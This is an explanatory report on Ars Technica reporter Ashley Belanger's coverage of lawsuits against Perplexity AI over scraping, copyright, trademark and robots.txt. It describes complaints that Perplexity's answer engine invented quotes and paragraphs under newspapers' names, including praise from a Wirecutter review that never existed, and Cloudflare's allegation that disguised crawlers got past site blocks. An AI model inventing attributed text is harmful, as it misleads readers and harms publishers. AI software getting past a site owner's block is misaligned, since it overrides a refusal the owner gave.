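# Ashley Belanger's reporting on lawsuits against Perplexity over scraping and news content

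## What has Ashley Belanger reported about Perplexity?

Ashley Belanger is a senior policy reporter at Ars Technica, an American technology news site. She came to the job from science journalism. MIT lists her in the 2020 class of its science-writing programme, though it gives her title as senior technology reporter. Knight Science Journalism @MIT's *Ashley Belanger* says she earlier investigated conditions at Florida domestic violence centres during the pandemic.

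Ashley Belanger covers subjects including lawsuits against Perplexity AI for Ars Technica. Four engineers founded the San Francisco company in 2022. Its search product, which it calls an answer engine, writes an answer with citations instead of listing links. Since October 2024, newspapers, a broadcaster, two reference publishers and the discussion site Reddit have sued Perplexity over the material behind those answers. The text of Belanger's articles was not available, so this account describes her coverage from titles, dates and bylines, and the disputes from court papers, company statements and other outlets.

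### How an answer engine works

A language model, a program that generates text from patterns in its training data, has no information about events after its training ended, such as a council's vote last night against a new stadium. To answer questions about such events, an answer engine uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): it fetches relevant documents and gives them to a language model to write the answer from.

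Before anyone asks a question, crawlers, which are programs that move automatically between web pages, copy text from websites into a searchable index. When the question about the stadium arrives, software turns it into one or more search queries, ranks the matching pages and may fetch fresh copies of the best ones. It then selects the passages closest to the question, perhaps four paragraphs from the local newspaper, two from a television station's site and a few lines of the council's minutes. The model receives those passages with the question and an instruction to answer from them and cite them. It then writes a short paragraph stating that the vote was seven to four and that the opponents disliked the public subsidy. A number after each sentence links to the source page, so the reader can still click through to the newspaper but has much less reason to.

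Publishers object that Perplexity's crawler copies their pages and that the finished answer may stay close to their wording. Encyclopaedia Britannica and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster also accuse Perplexity of "cannibalizing traffic" to their sites, as Bloomberg Law's *Britannica, Merriam-Webster Sue Perplexity AI Over Scraping* (2025) reported. GigaLaw's *Dow Jones, New York Post Sue Perplexity for AI Copyright Infringement* (2024) quotes the plaintiffs in that suit on Perplexity's own marketing slogan, "Skip the Links". The model can also generate a sentence that appears in none of the passages and attribute it to a newspaper. The New York Times argues that such false attribution violates its trademarks, according to Axios' *NYT sues Perplexity for copyright infringement* (2025).

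Perplexity describes the same process as ordinary search. In Law360's *NYT Says Perplexity Violating IP Law, AI Firm Claims Fair Use*, spokesperson Sara Platnick said the company does not scrape data to build foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products run on). She said it was "indexing web pages and surfacing factual content as citations", and nobody owns the copyright in facts. Nathan Barksdale, the company's head of legal, similarly says in Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Top Lawyer Bristles at Reddit, Amazon Litigation* that Perplexity indexes content just as any other search engine does. That fits the first half of the stadium example well, but the second half less well, since a conventional search engine provides only a link and a short extract, while an answer engine also composes a text that can stand in for the page.

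Outsiders know the general design better than Perplexity's version, which keeps changing. In *Perplexity trusts GPT-6 Astra with end-to-end systems*, an OpenAI customer story from September 2026, Perplexity cofounder Johnny Ho links improvements in the search engine to models that write better code, because the system can then write better programs for searching the web and summarising the results. That month, a federal court ordered Perplexity to give Britannica and Merriam-Webster more data about its retrieval system and its logs of user activity.

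### Scraping, robots.txt and the stages of a lawsuit

Scraping is the automated copying of content from web pages. Search engines depend on it, so scraping is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors not to fetch certain pages, but the file does not block them, and its legal force is disputed.

The complaint that opens a lawsuit consists of allegations, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose the examples. Most news articles about a complaint appear within a day or two of the filing, when reporters have little to go on besides the complaint itself and any comment from the defendant. Two of Belanger's titles, quoted below, include the word "lawsuit", so readers can see that the accusation comes from the plaintiff.

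A defendant often responds to a lawsuit with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end some or all of the claims early. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Perplexity filed a motion to dismiss against the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune on 27 February 2026. Bloomberg Law reported in *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) that the company argued any infringing answers resulted from what users typed, not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity". If a judge rejects an argument like that, the claim continues and the plaintiff still has to prove it.

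In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the suit against Perplexity by the New York Post and Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal. She decided that a Manhattan court had authority to hear it and that the case should not move to California. She did not rule on copying, though the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) makes the decision sound like a verdict on Perplexity's conduct.

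### The articles under her name

Searches bring up four relevant articles by Belanger. The earliest, from January 2025, is "AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers that ignore robots.txt". A tarpit traps crawlers by serving them an endless supply of generated pages, each linking to more. United Nations University's *Beyond Robot.txt* lists several, including Iocaine, which was inspired by an earlier tool called Nepenthes and sends crawlers into an "infinite maze of garbage". Others generate their pages with Markov chains, a simple statistical method that picks each word based on the words before it, so the text looks plausible but is meaningless. Tarpits are meant both to waste crawlers' time and to spoil the data that AI companies collect for training. The article's title doesn't name a company, but the subject is relevant to Perplexity because critics have accused it of ignoring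 robots.txt too.

Belanger's article closest to this subject is "Lawsuit: Reddit caught Perplexity 'red-handed' stealing data from Google results", of 23 October 2025. *Reddit Sues Perplexity for Scraping Its Data* (Curry, 2025) reported that Reddit accuses Perplexity of illegally scraping posts and comments from millions of its users. Reddit alleges that Perplexity and SerpApi, a company that sells access to Google's search results, took the posts from those results rather than from Reddit's own pages. "Red-handed" refers to a test that Reddit says it ran. A Manhattan federal judge largely declined to dismiss the case on 31 July 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The case was still running in November, when Perplexity gave up its attempt to use a law firm that had once represented Reddit.

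In April 2026, Belanger covered a privacy suit unrelated to news content in "Perplexity's 'Incognito Mode' is a 'sham,' lawsuit says". The suit was dismissed. In November, Chen (2026) reported on a separate suit, a class action over a browsing-history setting in Perplexity's Comet browser, in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*.

The fourth article, from July 2026, covers Google's suit against SerpApi. Perplexity is not a party, but the case tests a legal theory close to Reddit's. In *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accused SerpApi of bypassing security measures that protect other people's copyrighted content in search results. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed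 every claim on 20 July 2026 and gave Google 21 days to try to revive some of them. The Next Web quotes an interviewee named Rose, who told Ars Technica that Google had talked itself into "a little bit of a corner" because, if gathering material for its results pages counts as copying, the owners of that material could sue Google as well. The interview may come from Belanger's article, but the quotation alone does not establish that.

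Searches by title and byline found no article by Belanger on the Dow Jones or New York Times lawsuits against Perplexity, though search listings are incomplete and one may exist. Ars Technica covered the Dow Jones case in October 2024, but that report is listed in search results as a Financial Times article by Daniel Thomas and Cristina Criddle.

### Who owns Ars Technica

Ars Technica, where Belanger works, belongs to Condé Nast, a magazine publisher owned by Advance Publications. Advance is also a large shareholder in Reddit. According to Quartr's *Reddit (RDDT) Proxy filing summary*, a digest of the document Reddit sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, Advance Magazine Publishers has the right to name two of Reddit's directors and a non-voting observer, and to approve certain major corporate actions. Advance therefore stands to gain if Reddit wins its case against Perplexity,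 which Belanger covers.

In July 2024, Condé Nast sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand that often comes before a lawsuit. Engadget's *Condé Nast has reportedly accused AI search startup Perplexity of plagiarism*, citing The Information, reports that the letter accused Perplexity of plagiarism and told it to stop using Condé Nast's publications in its answers. Condé Nast is not among the plaintiffs in the table below.

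These interests are a reason to check the coverage against the court record, especially which suits get an article, which allegation goes into the headline, and how much room the defendant gets. They are not evidence that anyone at Advance or Condé Nast influenced a story. They also don't affect the strength of Reddit's allegations, which a judge will decide on evidence that both sides can examine.

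Other newsrooms also have a stake in the dispute. The Wall Street Journal's publisher, the New York Times and CNN are all suing Perplexity. Fortune, which published Nolan's (2025) *Perplexity, the $18 billion AI ‘answer machine,’ wants to play nice*, has an interest on the other side because in 2024 it joined Perplexity's programme for sharing advertising revenue with publishers.

### The suits over content

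Reddit's case is one of a series of lawsuits against Perplexity, most of them in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. The Chicago Tribune sued one day before the New York Times, according to *New York Times Expands AI Legal Battle With Copyright Lawsuit vs Perplexity*. CNN sued in 2026, and its suit brought the number of copyright actions against AI companies to 115, according to Jornal de Brasília's *CNN processa Perplexity* (2026).

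| Plaintiff | Filing date | Court | Main claim | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones and the New York Post | 21 October 2024 | Southern District of New York | Perplexity copied news articles and offered users a substitute for the publishers' sites | GigaLaw |
| Yomiuri Shimbun; then Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun together | August 2025 (two suits) | Tokyo District Court | Perplexity used newspaper articles without permission | Nolan |
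| Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster | 10 September 2025 | Southern District of New York | Perplexity scraped reference works and diverted their readers | Bloomberg Law |
| Reddit | October 2025 | Southern District of New York | Perplexity obtained users' posts by illegal scraping | Curry |
| Chicago Tribune | 4 December 2025 | Southern District of New York | Perplexity scraped and distributed Tribune articles without authorisation | *New York Times Expands AI Legal Battle With Copyright Lawsuit vs Perplexity* |
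| New York Times | 5 December 2025 | Southern District of New York | Perplexity repackaged near-verbatim copies and attributed invented text to the Times | Axios |
| CNN | May 2026 | Southern District of New York | Perplexity copied thousands of stories, photographs and videos | Jornal de Brasília |

A group of writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, has also sued Perplexity, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Nvidia and xAI for copyright infringement. A federal judge in California ruled that the writers must sue the companies separately, as Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reported.

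Perplexity has publicly been dismissive of the newspapers. Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's head of communication, said after the Times sued that publishers had been suing new technology companies for a hundred years, starting with radio, and that "it's never worked". In court the company has argued more narrowly. In August 2026 it asked the judge to trim CNN's suit, arguing that it cannot be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. It had made much the same argument against the Times and the Tribune six months earlier.

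## What do publishers say Perplexity copied and invented?

Two News Corp companies, Dow Jones and NYP Holdings (the New York Post's parent company), sued Perplexity on 21 October 2024. That July, they had written to Perplexity to object to its use of their articles and propose licensing talks. According to their *Complaint* (2024), Perplexity "did not bother to respond", but Perplexity disputes this. The letter has little bearing on whether the copying was illegal, but it could affect the damages, because US law allows larger awards for wilful copyright infringement.

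### Copies in the database and copies in the answers

The publishers' broadest claim is that Perplexity has copied hundreds of thousands of their articles into the database that supplies its language model with material. They believe it got some by crawling their sites and others from companies that license their work. In their view, each copy breaks the law as soon as it is made, whatever the answers later look like. They give the number "upon information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove, and add that only Perplexity knows the true figure.

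Some press reports turned this into a claim about training. Courthouse News' *News Corp outlets hit Bezos-backed AI startup with copyright suit*, for example, describes the publishers as accusing Perplexity of indexing their websites to train its model. The publishers distinguish indexing from training. Training changes the model, while the database stays outside it. A ruling that a company may train a model on copyrighted books therefore wouldn't automatically cover a system that gives the model this morning's article to summarize.

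A separate copyright claim concerns Perplexity's answers. In one example, a subscriber to Perplexity Pro, which then cost $20 a month, asked what the Post's lead sports columnist had recently said about the New York Mets. Perplexity described several pieces. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings allege that when the user asked for the full text of one, Perplexity provided all of it word for word. In another example, the free version wrote a detailed summary of a paywalled Wall Street Journal article. Infringement would be much easier to show for the Mets article. Copyright protects how an article tells its story but not the facts in it, so a court would have to decide how much of the Journal's expression the summary copied.

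### Invented text under real names

The publishers' remaining claim is about text that neither newspaper wrote. Perplexity can't have copied a paragraph that the Post never published, so the publishers rely on trademark law rather than copyright for this claim. Trademark law protects a name as a sign of where something comes from. They allege two violations of the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute. False designation of origin means using a name in a way likely to make people think its owner produced or approved something. Dilution means weakening a famous name, for instance by associating it with shoddy goods, even if nobody is confused.

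The clearest example involves an article that the Post printed on page 14 on 17 August 2024. A Perplexity Pro user asked for the full text. The first 139 words of the answer match the article's first 139 words. The next five paragraphs appear nowhere in the article, though Perplexity presented them as the Post's. The Post is suing over both the copied opening and the invented paragraphs.

In the Journal's example, Perplexity accurately summarized the paywalled article mentioned above. When the user then asked for key quotes, Perplexity supplied several, but the publishers say that only one phrase, "limited inventory and production capability", appears in the article. A reader would have little reason to doubt quotes that followed an accurate summary, and couldn't check them without a subscription.

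Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, has described the product's principle as "you're not supposed to say anything that you don't retrieve". The examples suggest that this is an instruction the model can fail to follow. In the Post's case, the system may have retrieved only the start of the article, and the model, asked for the full text, may have kept writing. The publishers don't know whether this happened, and Perplexity's brief doesn't address it.

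Later plaintiffs alleged other kinds of misattribution. Chicago Tribune's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Perplexity credited the newspaper with a passage that came word for word from CBS News. In that example, only the credit was invented, and any copyright claim over the words would belong to CBS.

The New York Times's *Complaint* (2025) has the most worrying example. Someone asked Perplexity which features Wirecutter, the Times's product-review site, liked about the Boppy lounger, a cushion for babies that its maker had recalled after infant deaths. Perplexity described Wirecutter's praise for the lounger, but Wirecutter had never reviewed it. The Times says none of the sources Perplexity cited led to a Wirecutter review. The question was leading because it contained a false premise, but a parent could easily ask it.

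Britannica and Merriam-Webster's *Complaint* (2025) extends the theory to text that Perplexity leaves out. A user asked for Britannica's article on quantum physics and then for the exact passages. Perplexity reproduced the sections on quantum mechanics and on fundamental forces but skipped the ones in between, on relativistic mechanics and conservation laws, without saying so. This argument is weaker than the others because someone who asks about quantum physics may not want the section on relativity, and an incomplete quotation is still Britannica's text.

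Perplexity responds to the trademark claims by saying that it names newspapers only to refer to them, which lawyers call nominative fair use. In its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), it argues that the Times gives no example of any other use, such as using the paper's name to advertise Perplexity. It also argues that the Times hasn't shown that the names Wirecutter and The Athletic (its sports publication) are famous enough for a dilution claim. The nominative fair use defence is convincing when an answer accurately summarises a Times article, because there is hardly another way to refer to the Times, but it is much less convincing for the lounger, where the name refers to a review that doesn't exist.

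A ruling in a case against OpenAI offers the newspapers some encouragement. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) reported that Judge Sidney Stein, who sits in the same New York court, let a dilution claim proceed even though the AI answers used famous names without any of the owner's content. His decision doesn't bind the judges in the Perplexity cases, and it concerned only whether the claim was legally possible.

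### "Skip the links", and Perplexity's replies

Perplexity's website once gave "Skip the Links" as the first reason to choose its product. The company appears to have since removed the slogan, but publishers keep quoting it because it bears on fair use, the defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair. They generally treat harm to the market for the original as the most important, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026). One federal judge who was otherwise sceptical of Meta's AI training ruled for the company because the authors who sued hadn't shown such harm. A conventional search engine can answer a claim of market harm by saying that it sends readers to the publisher's page, but Perplexity told its customers they didn't need to go there.

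The slogan is good evidence of what Perplexity was selling but poor evidence of how many readers the newspapers lost. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings report that Perplexity's citations brought them virtually no visits when the service was handling about 250 million queries a month. The Times cites a study by TollBit, a content-licensing company, which found that AI bots send 95.7 per cent less traffic to websites than traditional Google search does. TollBit has a commercial interest in that finding. Each missing click also isn't necessarily a lost reader, since many people who ask Perplexity about a Journal story would never have opened the Journal.

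When interviewers have asked Srinivas about this, he has pointed to the citations and said that people are noticing the traffic Perplexity sends them. The publishers answer that citing a source avoids plagiarism but not copyright infringement. They add that a citation may even discourage clicks, because it makes the answer look reliable enough that readers don't check the source.

Perplexity's other standard reply is that publishers can't own facts. In October 2024 it responded to the Dow Jones suit by accusing publishers of wanting to own publicly reported facts. When CNN sued in 2026, Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* quoted spokesperson Jesse Dwyer as saying, "You can't copyright facts." He is right about the law, and Perplexity opens its brief with *Feist*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision that confirms this. But this defence doesn't cover the Mets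 article, which Perplexity allegedly reproduced in full. In *Feist*, the Court also recognised that an author can own an original selection and arrangement of facts.

One example from Britannica and Merriam-Webster fits this second half of *Feist*. When asked for the top nine mysterious disappearances of people other than Amelia Earhart, Perplexity named the same nine people as a Britannica list, in the same order. The plaintiffs say the user hadn't asked for Britannica's content, but this slightly overstates their case because the question repeats the title of Britannica's article almost exactly.

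In July 2024, after several outlets had accused it of plagiarism, Perplexity announced a Publishers' Program that would share advertising revenue with publishers whose work its answers cite. Time, Der Spiegel and the Los Angeles Times are among those that have signed agreements. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings object that Perplexity was setting the price of articles it had already taken, and that it didn't disclose what share it would pay. Perplexity approached Britannica and Merriam-Webster in May 2025, and they spoke by phone on 9 May. By the two publishers' account, Perplexity gave no financial details and then repeatedly asked for a confidentiality agreement, which neither signed. They sued four months after the call.

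The publishers treat these deals as an admission that Perplexity should pay for content, but companies often pay to avoid a dispute they might win. The deals do help show that a market for such licences exists, as does News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, and lost licence fees are one form of the market harm that courts look for.

### What the later suits added

Japanese copyright law has a list of specific exceptions instead of a general fair-use defence, so the American arguments described here won't decide the Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi suits in Tokyo.

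Britannica and Merriam-Webster say Perplexity copies a page when it crawls the site, again when it feeds the page to the model, and a third time if the answer repeats the text. They also complain that Perplexity gave Merriam-Webster's definition of "plagiarize" word for word when a user asked how Merriam-Webster defines it. A correct answer to that question would probably have to quote the definition.

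The Chicago Tribune and the New York Times examined Perplexity's less familiar products, including Sonar, a model that outside developers pay to use in their own software. The Tribune gave Sonar the titles of articles and told it to retrieve each article, write its first 30 words and then write the rest. The newspaper alleges that Sonar reproduced long stretches verbatim. Perplexity's free search engine refused the same request because of "copyright restrictions". The Tribune's lawyers infer that Perplexity knows how to withhold protected text and supplies it to paying customers anyway. They may be right, but a language model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time, and the complaint describes only one refusal.

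Another product, the Search API, returns search results to other companies' software. The Times entered the title of its 2020 article about a man stuck with 17,700 bottles of hand sanitiser. The result included a "snippet" of more than a thousand words, far longer than the two-line extract on an ordinary results page, alongside a web address belonging to Gulf News, a newspaper in Dubai. The Tribune's equivalent example came from a law firm's website. So Perplexity can obtain an article without visiting the newspaper's own site, and blocking Perplexity's crawler doesn't necessarily keep a publisher's articles out of its search index.

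The Times also alleges that Comet, Perplexity's browser, summarised part of an article about Ukraine that only subscribers could read. CNN's suit makes similar claims about copying. Like the two newspapers' suits, it covers images and video as well as articles.

### Who makes the copy?

Perplexity's main argument against the claims about its answers is that users are responsible for those answers. Under US law a person directly infringes copyright only through "volitional conduct", roughly an act of their own that causes the copying. The owner of a copy shop doesn't infringe merely because a customer photocopies a novel there. Perplexity first used the argument against Britannica in November 2025, when it blamed "atypical usage", as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reported.

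Perplexity relies on a 2008 decision about Cablevision, a cable operator whose customers could record television programmes on its central computers. The programmes' owners sued, but the federal appeals court for New York held that the customer made each recording, because the system copied a programme only when a customer asked for it. Cablevision had chosen which channels to offer, but the judges didn't think that choice was close enough to the copying to make Cablevision the one doing it. Perplexity says its product works the same way, because the software carries out a user's typed request without any employee stepping in.

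The publishers' examples lend this argument some support. The publishers prompted Perplexity for "the first five paragraphs", "exact passages" or the contents of a named article. Perplexity calls this "highly atypical" behaviour that exists only because of the litigation. It adds that the two newspapers are suing over millions of works but have identified copied answers for only eleven articles with registered copyrights, six from the Tribune and five from the Times. They also have not disclosed how many attempts those eleven took. The Times argues in its complaint that the examples support an inference about the rest of the works, and that only Perplexity has the records of what users ask and receive.

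In May 2026 the newspapers told the court that Perplexity can't blame users for the output of a system it built, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), a running page on the case. The strength of the Cablevision comparison seems to depend on what the user asks. A Cablevision customer picked a programme and got that programme, and someone who asks Perplexity to reproduce a named Tribune article is in much the same position. But when someone asks what happened at last night's council meeting, Perplexity's software chooses the sources, selects the passages and writes the text.

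Perplexity itself cites a 2016 decision that points this way. In it, the same appeals court found volitional conduct by MP3tunes, a music service, because its system fetched copyrighted material that no user had specifically requested. This creates an evidence problem for the publishers, because the user looks most responsible when a prompt produces a whole article, while the ordinary questions for which Perplexity looks most responsible probably produce shorter and looser borrowing.

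The newspapers also argue that even if users are the infringers, Perplexity is liable for helping them. The Supreme Court made that harder to prove in March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. It held that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe, which means it either encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Perplexity argues that knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is no longer enough. If the court accepts both of Perplexity's arguments, the only person liable for a copied article may be the user who asked for it, and newspapers are unlikely to sue individual users.

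The newspapers could also rely on vicarious liability, which requires a direct financial interest in the infringement. Perplexity says they haven't plausibly alleged such an interest. The Tribune's claim that a paid product supplied what the free one would not provide may help the newspaper.

The volitional conduct argument doesn't cover the database, because Perplexity's crawler copies articles into the search index before any user asks about them. In its motion, Perplexity doesn't challenge the claims about the database, and describes them as resting on its own alleged acts. It still disputes those claims, and has argued in the Dow Jones case that copying content to build a searchable database has long counted as fair use. Winning on volitional conduct would therefore narrow the lawsuits but not end them. Responsibility is less clear for pages that Perplexity fetches live after a question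 arrives, because it could argue that the user causes those copies as well.

### Where the cases stand

On 21 August 2025, Judge Failla kept the Dow Jones case in New York because of Perplexity's ties to the state. The company had argued that its activities there had too little to do with the publishers' claims, according to *Dow Jones and Company Inc v Perplexity AI Inc* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. Failla found the company's contacts with the state "extensive". It had hired key employees and leased offices there, and had aimed advertisements and web pages at New Yorkers.

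The Times and the Tribune say the order also rejected an argument that the complaint failed to state a valid claim, but Bloomberg Law mentioned only the rulings on where the case should be heard. Either way, the order did not decide whether Perplexity had infringed.

Perplexity's motions against the other American publishers address the substance of the claims more fully. It refiled its motion against the Times and the Tribune on 17 April 2026, after both newspapers amended their complaints. News searches found no ruling on that motion, or on those against CNN and Britannica, by early December 2026. Reports on the suits mention no settlement either, but none is recent enough to rule one out. In September, the court in Britannica's case ordered Perplexity to hand over user logs, which could show how often ordinary questions produce copied or invented text. So far the publishers have had to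 infer that from their own tests.

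## Did Perplexity ignore robots.txt, and is that illegal?

A publisher that wants Perplexity's crawler to stay off its whole website can put two lines in its robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: PerplexityBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler and the second lists what it should avoid. A single slash covers every page on the site. A compliant crawler downloads this file first, looks for its own name and follows the rules under it, so PerplexityBot should not fetch any pages. These two lines don't apply to crawlers with other names, but a publisher can address all crawlers by using an asterisk instead of a name. If a site has no robots.txt file, a crawler may fetch anything.

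Martijn Koster devised robots.txt in 1994, and it has since become a proposed internet standard, *RFC 9309*, written by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. *RFC 9309* states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advises site owners who need to control access to use a real security measure, such as a login. It also warns that anyone can read the file, so listing a private page there reveals its address.

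### What Perplexity promised

Perplexity says on its help pages that it "respects robots.txt directives" and that its crawler "only crawls content in compliance with robots.txt". Reddit quotes both phrases in its complaint and says Perplexity gave it a similar assurance directly, after Reddit demanded in a May 2024 letter that it stop scraping.

Perplexity says it won't index any text from a site that disallows PerplexityBot, but it may still index the domain name, the headline and "a brief factual summary". It doesn't explain where the summary would come from if the crawler hasn't read the page. Perplexity also indexes material from other companies' crawlers, and says it has changed its agreements with those companies so that their crawlers respect robots.txt too, particularly on news sites.

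Perplexity has a second program, Perplexity-User, which visits web pages when someone asks a question. Botcrawl's *Perplexity-User* and Temso's *Perplexity-User*, entries in two independent directories of web crawlers, report that Perplexity says this program generally ignores robots.txt. Temso explains that this is because a user's request prompted the visit. So Perplexity apparently accepts that some of its software doesn't follow robots.txt, and disputes only that it should.

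This is hard to reconcile with another statement on the help page. Perplexity says there that users could once ask it to summarise a specific page even if robots.txt disallowed it, but that the company disabled the feature "to prevent misuse". Perplexity says this feature explains press reports that its crawlers ignored the file.

In 2024, WIRED and the developer Robb Knight both found that Perplexity was apparently ignoring robots.txt, according to the WIRED article quoted in Nieman Lab's *Perplexity is a bullshit machine*. WIRED had observed a machine "almost certainly operated by Perplexity" visiting off-limits parts of the websites of WIRED and other Condé Nast publications. WIRED then reported that Amazon, which hosts Perplexity's systems, was investigating whether Perplexity respected the file, according to Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (2024).

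Some site owners have stopped relying on robots.txt requests. Belanger's January 2025 article covers those who set tarpits to trap crawlers. Others use a company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites and can block visitors the owners don't want.

### Cloudflare's test

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get past such blocks. Corral, Singhal and colleagues write in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that customers had complained that Perplexity could still get their content, even though they had disallowed it in robots.txt and set their firewalls to block both PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare confirmed that the blocks were working.

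Cloudflare bought several new domains for a test. No search engine had indexed them, and Cloudflare hadn't made them public anywhere a crawler might discover them. It gave each site a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots, and firewall rules that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity questions about the domains, the answers described their content in detail.

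Cloudflare attributed this to a crawler that Perplexity hadn't declared. It said that after the firewall blocked the declared crawler, more requests came from software posing as an ordinary web browser, using internet addresses that Perplexity doesn't list as its own. Cloudflare then used machine learning and network data to recognise the same software on other sites. It estimated that the disguised crawler made three to six million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity-User.

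The best evidence that the disguised crawler was Perplexity's is that Perplexity's answers became less specific after Cloudflare blocked that crawler as well. Perplexity then tried to answer from other websites, and the loss of detail suggests that the disguised crawler had been supplying it.

Cloudflare also ran the test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's equivalent of Perplexity-User read the robots.txt file and stopped. Cloudflare then removed the robots.txt rule but still blocked the program, which stopped again. Cloudflare saw no disguised visits afterwards.

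These results are fairly convincing, but Cloudflare doesn't say how many sites it set up or how many questions it asked. It also sells bot management tools, as iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* noted, and it recommended them in its post about the results.

Perplexity could hardly have found Cloudflare's test sites by following links, so it presumably visited them because Cloudflare's questions named them. The test therefore covered fetching pages for a user, and it doesn't show that PerplexityBot ignores robots.txt when it builds the search index. But it does cast doubt on Perplexity's statement that users can no longer get summaries of disallowed pages.

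### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity denied the accusation. Its spokesperson Jesse Dwyer called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch" and said the screenshots didn't show that Perplexity had accessed any content. He also told TechCrunch that the crawler "isn't even ours", according to Storyboard18's *Cloudflare accuses AI startup Perplexity of bypassing anti-scraping rules*.

TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reported the company's longer reply on X. Perplexity said Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, which provides web browsers running on remote computers. It said the three to six million daily requests were unrelated BrowserBase traffic, and that Perplexity itself used the service for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also accused Cloudflare of obscuring its methods and of wanting "a clever publicity moment" at the expense of its own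 customer.

Perplexity argues more broadly that fetching a page for a user isn't crawling. A traditional crawler visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Perplexity says its assistant visits a page only when a user's question calls for it. Search Engine Land's *AI search fight* reported that the company compared these visits to what a browser or an email client does, and said rules designed for traditional crawlers shouldn't apply to it.

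Perplexity's BrowserBase explanation directly addresses Cloudflare's traffic estimate, which was more than sixty times too high if Perplexity is right. But other companies' use of BrowserBase wouldn't explain how Perplexity could describe sites that Cloudflare had kept unlisted. Perplexity may itself have visited those test sites through BrowserBase, since it admits to using the service for some tasks. Its only response about the test sites is Dwyer's claim that the screenshots don't show access, which conflicts with Cloudflare's description of the answers Perplexity gave.

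Daring Fireball (2025), a technology blog, complained that Perplexity hadn't tried to explain why a generic browser identity appeared after a site blocked its declared crawlers. This is slightly unfair, because Perplexity had said that the generic traffic belonged to someone else. But unrelated traffic probably wouldn't reach an unlisted site just after the firewall had blocked Perplexity. News reports of Perplexity's reply also don't mention any response to the ChatGPT comparison, which matters because ChatGPT was also fetching pages for a user but stopped.

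Perplexity's distinction between crawling and fetching has some merit. Nobody expects a person to check robots.txt before opening a page in a browser, and Koster and colleagues give search engines' link-following programs as their example of crawlers. However, they also describe crawlers as "automated clients", which could include Perplexity-User. Techdirt had already raised the question of whether the file was for all robots or only for crawlers in 2024.

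Publishers probably care less about the distinction, since an answer can replace a visit to their sites whether Perplexity fetched the page last week or a second ago. Even if robots.txt doesn't apply to visits made for a user, that wouldn't justify disguising them, because a site owner who blocks Perplexity-User in a firewall has refused the kind of visit Perplexity is defending.

### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

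The main ruling on whether AI companies may ignore robots.txt is in the OpenAI decision in which Judge Stein let a trademark dilution claim proceed. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and IGN, alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, copied its websites even though their robots.txt files disallowed it. Ziff Davis argued that this violated Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Stein dismissed the Section 1201 claim on 15 December 2025 (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Barry Sookman's blog describes the ruling as the first of its kind in AI copyright litigation.

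Section 1201 protects only a measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. Congress defined this as a measure, such as a password, that normally requires a visitor to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. Judge Stein decided that robots.txt controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, because a crawler can reach the page just by "impertinently disregarding the request".

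His second reason for dismissing the claim was that even if robots.txt did control access, ignoring it wouldn't be circumvention. Circumvention requires an action that disables the control, such as decrypting a file or hacking into a computer.

Ziff Davis had relied on a 2007 Pennsylvania case, *Healthcare Advocates*, in which a court did treat robots.txt as a technical control. In that case, a robots.txt file actually prevented users of the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, from viewing a site's old pages. The Pennsylvania court warned against applying its finding to robots.txt files in general.

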